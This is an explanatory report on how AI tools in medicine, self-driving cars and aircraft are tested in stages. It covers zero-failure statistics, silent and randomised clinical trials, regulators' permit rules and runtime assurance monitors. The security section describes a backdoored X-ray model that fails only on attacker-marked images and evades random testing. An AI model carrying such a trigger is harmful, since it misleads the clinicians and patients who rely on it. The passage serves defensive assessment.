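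Adding vehicles uses up the permitted operation faster. Suppose a factory has run five vehicles for two clean years, and its multiple is 5. The same five vehicles could continue for ten years. If the manufacturer instead adds ten vehicles a month, the permitted operation would last only about ten months, though this period lengthens again as clean operation accumulates. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep the period above 15 months. A manufacturer can therefore control its risk by changing how fast it expands.

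#### Objections to learning in use

The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this approach exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider it ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. This is easier to accept for volunteers than for pedestrians, who have not agreed to take part. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that some uncertainty is unavoidable because only large-scale use can resolve it. They want developers to combine validation, rigorous engineering, feedback from use and a good safety culture before deciding to deploy.

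The method also has no good way to deal with a mishap. A single mishap caused by the design proves that the design has a fault, which wipes out all the accumulated confidence. This is reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in the first 100,000, the company should be alarmed. Much later, even a safe fleet will have had some accidents, and Bishop and colleagues say that the method is no longer suitable by then. Once there have been enough accidents, the company can use ordinary accident statistics instead.

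### Where does the prior come from?

This arithmetic is useless if the prior is unjustified. Developers have been badly wrong about expensive, carefully checked systems. Bishop and colleagues note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Even a small doubt about a strong safety claim can account for most of the estimated risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers an assessor who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is one in ten million, but thinks it could otherwise be one in a hundred. The average is about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. He suggests looking for a "backup claim", a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If other evidence limited the bad case to one in ten thousand,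 the average would fall to about one in a hundred thousand.

Evidence for a prior can come from careful development, simulation, mathematical proof and the record of similar systems. The UK's nuclear regulator wants both evidence of excellent production and independent checks, including statistical testing. Western civil aviation regulators accept demonstrated good practice for software and do not require a statistical argument about its design faults.

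Machine learning makes a strong prior harder to justify, because engineers cannot inspect a neural network as they would ordinary code. A strong prior is easier to justify for a simple safety mechanism around the network. A vehicle in a mine, for example, might have an emergency brake that only needs to detect obstacles on a known route. Bishop and colleagues think such a system could plausibly be free of dangerous faults, but they do not think the same of a car for public roads. The X-ray program has a similar protection, the rule that a radiologist reads every image within four hours. The reliability of that rule depends on staffing, so duty rosters may be better evidence for it than another thousand test images.

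### When trials are alike, or unlike real use

Trials are rarely independent. If the 299 clean trials came from 30 patients, with about ten similar images each, they would provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the team could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Salako and Muhammad (2026) acknowledge the same problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, because a car's safety monitor makes successive decisions about almost the same scene. One remedy is to count larger units, such as patients instead of images, or trips instead of decisions. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare enough.

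The trials must also be a fair sample of future use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers need to know accurately how often each situation arises and sample from those situations at random, which haphazard use does not achieve. A single test car cannot cover every region where a later fleet will drive, and a trial held in summer gives little evidence about performance in winter.

One reply is to calculate a separate bound for each situation. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for self-driving cars, using a separate failure probability for each driving situation instead of one figure for total mileage. If only 30 of the 299 X-ray patients were children, the bound for children would again be about 10%. If the next stage were 1,000 uses in a children's hospital, there could then be nearly 100 failures rather than ten. Another reply is to make the trials harder than real use. If difficult cases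 make up a larger share of the test than of the next stage, and each kind of case is otherwise realistic, the failure rate in the test should be at least as high as in the next stage.

Supervision can also make it unclear whether a trial was free of failures, because when a safety driver brakes, nobody sees what the car would have done. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct the missing outcome from recordings and simulation, though the result depends on the simulation. A cautious team would count every override as a failure unless it had good evidence otherwise. It should also record the type of failure, because a false alarm and a missed hazard have very different consequences. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors using logs without this detail can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

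### What happens to the evidence after an update?

On the strictest view, any update resets the count of successful trials to zero. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. For an X-ray program retrained every month, a hospital would need 299 new failure-free trials a month to keep ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests that this may be too strict. Small changes occasionally make a system much less reliable, but usually they don't, so the old evidence is still relevant, though weaker.

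They carry it over with an explicit probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues had worked out what this means for the car with 69 million clean miles:

| Confidence that the update made the car no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. This surprising result arises because the calculation for the old version started with 90% confidence that it was a hundred times safer than a human driver, while the calculation for the new version assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old one. If the developers could justify the original prior for the new version, they would do better to start again from that prior.

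The argument that the new system is no worse than the old one therefore has to be strong. It is strong for adding an independent safety monitor, because the new system should fail only where the old one would also have failed. It is weaker for fixing a known defect, since repairs sometimes introduce new defects. It is weaker still for retraining, which can change a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the original problem. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might just make its failure rate fluctuate.

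For the X-ray program, the team can compare the two versions directly by running both on archived images. If it tests 2,995 images and finds none on which only the new version fails, it can rule out a rate of new failures above 0.1% with 95% confidence. If earlier tests showed with 95% confidence that the old version's failure rate was at most 1%, the new version's is at most about 1.1%. Confidence in that combined limit is 90%, because either estimate could be wrong. This works only if the archived images resemble those of current patients and the developers have not used them to choose the new version.

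### Why clean trials say little about security

An attacker looks for inputs that the trials did not include. The poisoned X-ray program could rank three million ordinary images without a failure and then fail on every image that the attacker marks. More random testing wouldn't reveal this unless the test images happened to include the mark.

Trials by hostile testers are better evidence, but the bound then covers only similar attacks by similar people. If 299 attempted attacks fail, the team can conclude that fewer than 1% of attacks like those would succeed. Real attackers learn from each failure, and once they find a method that works they can use it repeatedly. Security also weakens with time. A newly published attack can suddenly make a system less secure, even if the software hasn't changed. Bloomfield and Rushby include growing security exposure among the changes that can make past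 operation a poor guide to the future.

Limits on what a successful attacker could do provide better evidence. If the X-ray program's account can only reorder one department's list, taking over the program does not by itself let anyone delete patient records. The team can check those permissions without estimating how often attacks will happen. The four-hour rule also limits the delay a marked image can cause, if the radiologists read the image without relying on the program's score.

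## How do hospitals stage the testing of AI?

A hospital that tests an AI tool thoroughly takes it through five steps, and the tool does not affect patients' care until the third. Approval and consent arrangements differ between countries, so the table gives only the usual ones.

| Step | Question | Approval and consent | Possible harm | What opens the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Does the tool work on past patients' records? | An ethics board, which often waives individual consent | A leak of records | Good accuracy on patients outside the training data |
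| Silent trial | Does it work on current patients and live data? | An ethics board, often by a quicker route, and the department concerned | A leak, or a correct warning that nobody sees | Stable accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance |
| Small live evaluation | Can staff use it safely? | An ethics board and sometimes a regulator; staff and often patients consent | Bad advice reaches a few patients | Few serious errors, and a design that has stopped changing |
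| Randomised trial | Are patients better off with it? | The same bodies; patients usually consent, though rules vary if the trial randomises clinicians | Bad advice reaches hundreds or thousands of patients | A benefit worth the cost |
| Monitoring in routine use | Does it still work? | Hospital management; patients seldom give separate consent | Errors spread until somebody notices | Continued use after each review |

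Many projects skip a stage of testing. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined groups that had introduced models to predict which adult inpatients would deteriorate. It reports that 71% of the groups had run silent or other prospective evaluations, and half had run a small clinical trial. Every group that reported fewer deaths had run a small trial, typically for about ten months. This doesn't prove the trials helped, because a well-funded hospital may be better at both running trials and keeping patients alive.

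### Testing on past records

Retrospective validation is inexpensive and doesn't expose patients to the tool's advice, but it can only compare the tool's output with existing records. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared the antibiotics that a language model suggested for 493 past hospital admissions with those that doctors had prescribed. The model followed a set of rules for careful antibiotic use more closely than the doctors did. Nobody received the model's prescriptions, so the comparison can't show whether patients would have recovered faster. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends a silent trial on new patients, followed by a trial with doctors in control.

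The paper calls its method "shadow-mode", even though it used only old records, not live ones. The difference matters because old records are more complete. A blood test taken at eight in the morning may not appear in the system until noon, but a year later the record shows it under eight o'clock. A model tested on that record gets information it would not have had at the time.

### How a silent trial works

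Hospitals hide a silent trial's output from the clinical team in different ways. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions. A model predicted on admission how long each child would stay, and the hospital's computers stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. Researchers then compared the predictions with the actual lengths of stay and calculated the results for each month, which makes a gradual decline in the model's performance easier to spot.

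In the systematic review of deterioration models, silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. The right length depends mainly on how often the condition occurs. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a team needs roughly 140 patients who have the disease. A department that sees ten pneumonia cases a week would need 14 weeks to find that many. A large hospital network could find them in about a day, but it would still have reason to continue the evaluation into another season.

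Besides accuracy, a silent trial can test data security, fairness to local patients, the choice of risk thresholds and whether the tool fits into the hospital's routine, according to *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that in the United States a silent study typically qualifies for expedited review by an ethics board, but the board must also decide whether the tool is legally a medical device. The guide also says the team should test the tool on difficult images, such as those distorted by metal implants, before any clinician uses it.

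The team also needs a rule for when to break the silence and tell clinicians what the tool has found. Suppose the X-ray program flags a collapsed lung that the radiologist has missed. Researchers who check the scores every day may feel obliged to telephone the ward, but if they only check after three months, it will be too late to act on the warning. The trial is meant to find out whether the tool is reliable, so alerting the ward, though it seems kinder, assumes something not yet established.

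### The Toronto kidney trial

One of the best-documented silent trials took place at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Most cases clear up without treatment, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. To identify these children, doctors repeat ultrasound scans for years and may order tests that involve catheters and radioactive tracers. The model was meant to estimate from an early ultrasound whether a child would need an operation, sparing the others some of these tests.

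The researchers trained and tested it on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. They measured its performance partly by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC), which is the chance that a model scores a random obstructed kidney higher than a random unobstructed one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. On scans held out from the original set, the model's AUROC was 0.90. The clinical experts considered a missed obstruction especially harmful, so the team set the warning threshold to catch about 90% of obstructions.

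The silent trial lasted from August to December 2020. Doctors treated the children as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the same day's ultrasounds and later recorded which children had surgery. On 523 new scans, the AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. In a live clinic, it would have raised a false alarm for all 105 children in the trial who had no obstruction.

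The model performed poorly in the silent trial mainly because the image files were in a different format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and ran them through the image-only model, its AUROC rose to 0.84. They had first suspected differences between the patients, because children in the silent trial were younger than those in the training data and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

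They then retrained the model on the old and new scans together and held a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scans from the original set | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after conversion to JPEG, with age and side | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining, with age and side | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

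The recovery is impressive, but the final model still raised many false alarms. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed an obstructed kidney. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%, the model would have flagged about 73 of those 75 scans and about 290 of the other 636, so only about one warning in five would have been correct. That may be acceptable if a warning leads to another ultrasound, but not if it leads directly to a catheter.

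Kwong and colleagues also checked the model separately by sex, side of the swelling, scanner and postal district. They report that specificity was above 50% in every group, although their table gives 48% for swelling on the left. Sensitivity for girls was 100%, but that figure comes from only six scans of obstructed kidneys. By the zero-failure calculation, six scans without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 40%, and the scans may have come from fewer than six girls.

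The trial also showed that a user with no training could get a prediction in under a minute. Of 44 families who filled in a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor. Their concerns helped the team decide what to explain to families.

### What no silent trial can show

Because no clinician reacts to the output, a silent trial can't show whether doctors would have believed it, ignored it or changed the treatment. It also can't show whether changing the treatment would have helped. An accurate warning is useless if the doctor already knew about the problem or the patient has gone home.

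Clinicians' lack of reaction is useful because it keeps the tool from changing the outcomes used to judge it. In Toronto, the model's scores were checked against whether surgeons operated. If surgeons had seen a high score, it might have persuaded them to operate, and the operation would then have counted as proof that the score was correct. Even with the scores hidden, surgery is an imperfect measure of obstruction, because the decision also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

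Hospitals have no agreed way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of these trials that Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published in *Nature Health* the same year. The review found that methods varied widely, some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, a co-author, wants silent trials to become mandatory. That seems premature until a standard defines them, since a hospital could satisfy such a rule with two weeks of data and a single accuracy figure. McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance.

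### Small live evaluations and DECIDE-AI

The next step is to let a few clinicians use the tool on real patients. Drug developers have long run small early trials to look for side effects and settle the dose before a large trial, but AI developers have often gone straight from accuracy figures to a large trial or to sales. DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022, lists what researchers should report from small early studies of AI tools. A panel of 151 experts from 18 countries agreed on its 27 items, 17 specific to AI and ten that apply to clinical studies generally.

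An accuracy study tests the tool, while DECIDE-AI also requires researchers to describe the people who use it. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, covers the intended users, the tool's planned place in the patient's care, its expected effect on patients, safety results, and an evaluation of *human factors*, meaning how people work with the tool in practice. An accuracy study of the X-ray program might report that the program found 98% of pneumonias. A DECIDE-AI report would add how much training the radiologists had, how often they overruled the program, whether the developers changed the software during the study, and what went wrong.

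These details help researchers design the larger trial. If radiologists ignore half the warnings, the team can find out why and fix the cause before it recruits thousands of patients. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline with no pass marks, so a study can follow it fully even if the tool it describes is unfit for use.

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, did much of this testing before a large trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda began with fixed decision trees that reminded staff about common conditions, but these could not cover the variety of patients its clinicians saw. Penda then tried an early language-model assistant. Care improved in some respects, but Penda needed the advice to appear at the important moments without so many alerts that staff stopped reading them. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences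 and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers data from every consultation between February and October 2024 and the views of 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care.

### From pilot to randomised trial

Penda's later tool, AI Consult, entered a randomised trial in 2025. It read what the clinician typed into the medical record, suggested diagnoses and treatments, and marked possible problems in green, yellow or red, all of which clinicians could ignore. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

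Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw and adjusted differences were in opposite directions, and neither was distinguishable from no effect. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

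The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that independent clinicians rated the AI group's notes and treatment plans as better, without knowing which records came from that group. Better plans may have made little difference to patients' health because many primary-care patients recover whatever the doctor does. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. A trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%, even if every patient's result were independent of the others. The university estimates that detecting modest effects could take more than 100,000 patients. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a tool will therefore often have to rely on evidence about the quality of care.

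Oncology News' *AI triage shows no impact on lung cancer diagnostic timelines* describes another trial, which tested almost exactly what the hypothetical X-ray program does. Researchers randomised whether AI was used to move suspicious chest X-rays from primary care up the reading list, hoping to diagnose lung cancer sooner. The software had done well on past images. Patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan in both groups, and the median times to diagnosis were 44 and 46 days. One likely explanation is that the reading list was not the main cause of delay. If a patient waits a day for a radiologist and seven weeks for a scanner, perfect sorting can save at most that one day. A silent trial would not have tested whether faster reading led to faster diagnosis, but the hospital could have looked up how long each step took before buying any software.

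Trials can also fail because clinicians don't use the tool. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, discusses a trial in *The Lancet* in which doctors made little use of an AI stethoscope for detecting heart disease. The researchers found valve disease 1.92 times as often in patients examined with the stethoscope as in similar patients in the control group. That comparison is no longer randomised, because doctors may have chosen the stethoscope for patients they already suspected of having heart trouble, and matching on recorded details may not correct for unrecorded suspicions. The fair test compares everyone assigned to each group, whether or not anyone used the device.

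*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI and found that 22 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Most of those measures concerned steps in care rather than patients' health, and only seven trials had a low risk of bias. However, the review also found that tools for reading images reduced major events such as heart attacks by about 26%.

### Monitoring in routine use

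Hospitals have to notice when a tool in daily use gets worse. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of clinical AI after development, selected from 628 records. Only some of the studies involved monitoring a tool in live use. Most came from rich countries, and many concerned radiology.

These few studies show why a single accuracy figure is not enough. In one, a model kept ranking patients in nearly the right order while its risk estimates became wrong. Such a model might estimate a patient's risk of dying at 20% when the true risk was 10%, and a ward that treats patients with an estimated risk of 15% or more would then treat too many people. In another study, false alarms varied with the make of scanner, and one radiologist had probably made a mistake by following the software.

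A useful model can also appear inaccurate because staff act on its warnings. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and nurses prevent this in 40 of them. In the hospital's records, those 40 warnings will look like false alarms. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the model may learn to stop warning about the patients whom nurses can save. El Arab and colleagues cite work on monitoring methods that account for this effect. A hospital could also record what staff did after each warning, or run a new version silently alongside the old one, though neither fully removes the problem.

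Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. In the reviewed studies, hospitals changed which images went to the software, replaced a model or had a consultant read the images again. Smaller hospitals may lack the staff to respond in these ways.

### What American regulators require

A company that tests an unapproved device on patients under an investigational device exemption needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board if the study poses a significant risk. For most other studies, the ethics board's approval is enough.

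Companies often don't need a randomised trial to market an AI device. Most AI devices reach the US market through *510(k) clearance*, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that they could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial, and that researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness. The search would have missed unregistered and unpublished work, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that measures patients' health. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a cleared product has been through all five steps. Clearance also provides little evidence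 of how well the product will work with a particular hospital's scanners and file formats, so a silent trial is still worthwhile.

#### Plans for later changes

A company normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before significantly changing a device, which is impractical for a model that it retrains often. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company can instead describe future changes in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

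Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that such a plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects. For the X-ray program, the plan might allow retraining every three months on images from the same types of scanner. A new version would have to find at least 98% of the pneumonias in a locked set of test images and do no worse for children than the old version. If it failed, the old version would stay in use. A version that also looked for tuberculosis would fall outside the plan.

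Because the regulator approves the test in advance and doesn't see each result before release, the quality of the test matters a great deal. If the developers use the same locked images for every update, they may gradually select versions that suit those images, so they should also state in the plan when they will replace the images.

### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, in which companies and officials work out how existing rules apply to new kinds of AI device. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies. Phase 2 ended in March 2026. It involved seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

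In the Airlock, companies can test a device in a virtual environment, on artificial data or anonymised past patient records, and then in a clinical setting under supervision. According to the NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration*, neither test affects patients' care. The Airlock therefore corresponds to the first two steps of hospital testing and can't show whether a device improves patients' health.

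The programme found that devices built on language models can drift beyond their intended purpose unless developers restrict them. For example, a note-taking tool might begin to suggest diagnoses, which nobody has tested it for. The programme also found that the pass marks in a plan for later changes should reflect what matters clinically. A loss of two percentage points in accuracy could mean a few blurred images sent back or a few missed cancers, so a company that sets this limit because it looks strict could still allow clinically important errors.

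These findings come from companies with products to sell. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the agency advised on the questions and methods, but the companies ran all the tests and analysed the results. This arrangement is reasonable for a programme meant to find gaps in the rules, but it makes the case studies weak evidence that any particular product is safe. On 6 October 2026 the agency announced a third phase, and MHRA's *AI Airlock* says multi-year funding will allow longer tests.

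## How are self-driving vehicles and AI-flown aircraft staged?

Most developers of self-driving vehicles take them through five stages. They run the driving software in simulation, then on a closed track, and then on public roads with a safety driver who can take over. Next they test vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally they use them to carry paying passengers or freight. The best-known AI-flown aircraft, a US test jet called the X-62A, has gone through similar stages but only as far as supervised tests, and it always carries a safety pilot.

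The supervisor of a self-driving car or an AI-flown jet may have only a second or two to intervene, whereas a hospital doctor usually has minutes or hours to reject bad advice from a program. Staging for both cars and aircraft therefore depends heavily on who, or what, can take control.

### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. It adopted a major revision of its rules in April 2026. The California Teamsters have promised to challenge the revised rules in court, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

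California DMV's testing rules, the *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, keep a vehicle off public roads until its manufacturer has tested it under controlled conditions. Those conditions must resemble, as closely as practicable, each *operational design domain* in which the vehicle will drive, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other circumstances its developers designed it for. The manufacturer decides whether the results are good enough, but the DMV reviews its wider safety argument before issuing a permit.

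For the first permit, the manufacturer must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Its safety drivers need a good driving record and practice in recovering from dangerous situations. Their training must match each driver's experience to the system's maturity, presumably so that novices don't supervise the least predictable software. Members of the public may ride along, but the manufacturer can't charge them.

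The manufacturer needs a second permit to remove the driver. The vehicle must have a communication link to remote staff, who must answer emergency services within 30 seconds. It must also be able to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop when it can't or shouldn't continue the trip. The manufacturer must notify local authorities of the tests in writing, but doesn't need their consent.

The third permit allows deployment. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8* requires the manufacturer to certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside its operational design domain. Covington notes that the DMV must also find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

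Each step has a minimum number of miles in autonomous mode on public roads:

| Step | Light vehicles | Low-speed vehicles (up to 25 mph) | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Without a driver, before driverless deployment | Another 50,000 | Another 10,000 | Another 500,000 |
| Before certain later changes | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

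California previously barred self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds, while developers made significant progress in Texas and other states, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers can now count miles driven in other states toward up to 400,000 of each 500,000 test miles if they supply the same data for them.

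These thresholds prove little by themselves and are better understood as a minimum amount of experience on the relevant roads than as statistical tests. By the zero-failure bound, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above about one crash per 17,000 miles, roughly 30 times the rate of police-reported crashes in ordinary American driving. The thresholds also don't require the miles to be free of crashes.

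Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. The rules require the safety case to cover 14 subjects. Ten apply from the first public test, including cybersecurity, maintenance and crash response. The other four apply only to driverless vehicles: the operational design domain, remote operations, interactions with emergency services, and misuse by passengers.

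This is stricter about early security than the FDA's approach to medical trials, in which a threat model is optional. It is also stricter than California's earlier rules, under which a manufacturer had to certify before deployment that the vehicle met industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks (PropertyCasualty360, *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2018). Manufacturers must now describe their evidence, and do so before testing on public roads, though the rules don't set a minimum level of security.

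A manufacturer must apply again if it makes any of seven changes to its driverless tests, such as using a new type of road, a new area or a different model of vehicle. Updating the driving software is not one of the seven, although the manufacturer must list each vehicle's software version in its application to the DMV. Raising the top speed counts only if the increase is more than 15 mph. On this wording, a manufacturer could raise a vehicle's top speed from 35 to 50 mph without a new application, even though the braking distance at top speed would roughly double.

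### Reporting, and how a permit is withdrawn

While safety drivers are in the vehicles, the manufacturer must report to the DMV each month every time a driver took over because the system had failed, even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. Once the vehicles run without safety drivers, the manufacturer reports *immobilisations*, in which a vehicle stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive or retrieve it. It also reports whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks.

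The manufacturer also reports crashes, mileage and hard braking, and each vehicle must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. Police can issue a notice when a self-driving vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. Several of the monthly reports were not required until 120 days after the new rules took effect, so it is too early to tell how well they predict serious crashes.

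If something goes wrong, the DMV can reduce the fleet's size, area or hours of operation, or require a person in the vehicle. It normally gives 15 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it must act immediately if testing poses an imminent hazard. The manufacturer can demand a hearing. After a suspension, the manufacturer may not resume testing until it has described how it dealt with the problem. A manufacturer that loses its permit for testing with drivers also loses its permit for driverless testing.

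### The suspension of Cruise

In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run a paid driverless service throughout San Francisco at all hours. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The pedestrian accident described earlier happened on 2 October.

The car had stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her. Pulling over is often a sensible response to a crash, but here it made her injuries worse.

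On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that staff who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out.

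The suspension still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers, so it returned the company to an earlier stage. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The 2026 rules let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit over an unreasonable risk of causing injury or of "exacerbating injury", and the latter wording fits this accident. They also explicitly let the DMV cut the size of a fleet, which it had done by request in August 2023.

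### How safe are driverless fleets?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers in the same areas.

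Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the human crash rates are estimates, partly because drivers don't report every crash to the police. Insurance claims avoid some of this problem. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers, over 25.3 million miles. Small errors in the human figures can't explain differences this large.

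Still, 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to assess the death rate. The figures also describe one company's cars on the roads it chose, so a new company with the same kind of permit can't rely on them. Cars with a low crash rate can still have a specific dangerous fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

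### The United Kingdom

The UK requires fewer formal approvals before testing. A company can test a self-driving vehicle on public roads without a special permit, as long as the vehicle is roadworthy and insured, and a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, is ready to take control.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets stricter requirements at a later stage, when a company seeks authorisation for a vehicle to drive itself. The Act requires safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to put the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

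The Act has no equivalent of California's 50,000 miles. Its standard, a comparison with good human drivers, is closer to what the public wants to know, but someone still has to decide how to measure it. California's mileage is easy to check but is a weaker measure of safety. A regulator could use both, requiring a minimum mileage before each step and the comparison with human drivers before large-scale use.

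### Runtime assurance

A safety driver can limit the harm that unproven software does. *Runtime assurance* does this automatically, using a simpler, trusted mechanism that monitors an AI component in operation and takes over when the component is about to cross a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach for neural networks because engineers can't rule out faults in them and so have to plan for failures.

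Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a common version called the Simplex architecture. Suppose an AI agent is flying a jet that must stay above 1,500 metres:

1. The *monitor* reads the jet's height and rate of descent many times a second, from ordinary instruments.
2. It compares them with a *limit*, which has to be higher than 1,500 metres because the jet will keep falling while it recovers.
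3. If the jet reaches the limit, the *switch* disconnects the AI agent from the controls.
4. The *trusted fallback*, a conventional autopilot that engineers have checked thoroughly, levels the wings and pulls up. It then gives control to the pilot, or back to the agent once the jet is well clear.

In simplified form, the limit is

height = floor + *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed of descent, *t* is the delay before the jet begins to pull up, and *a* is its upward acceleration after that. With a descent of 150 metres per second, a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, the jet loses 450 metres, so the switch must act at 1,950 metres. At 250 metres per second, it must act at about 2,670. A fixed limit would therefore be too low for a steep dive or needlessly high for a gentle one.

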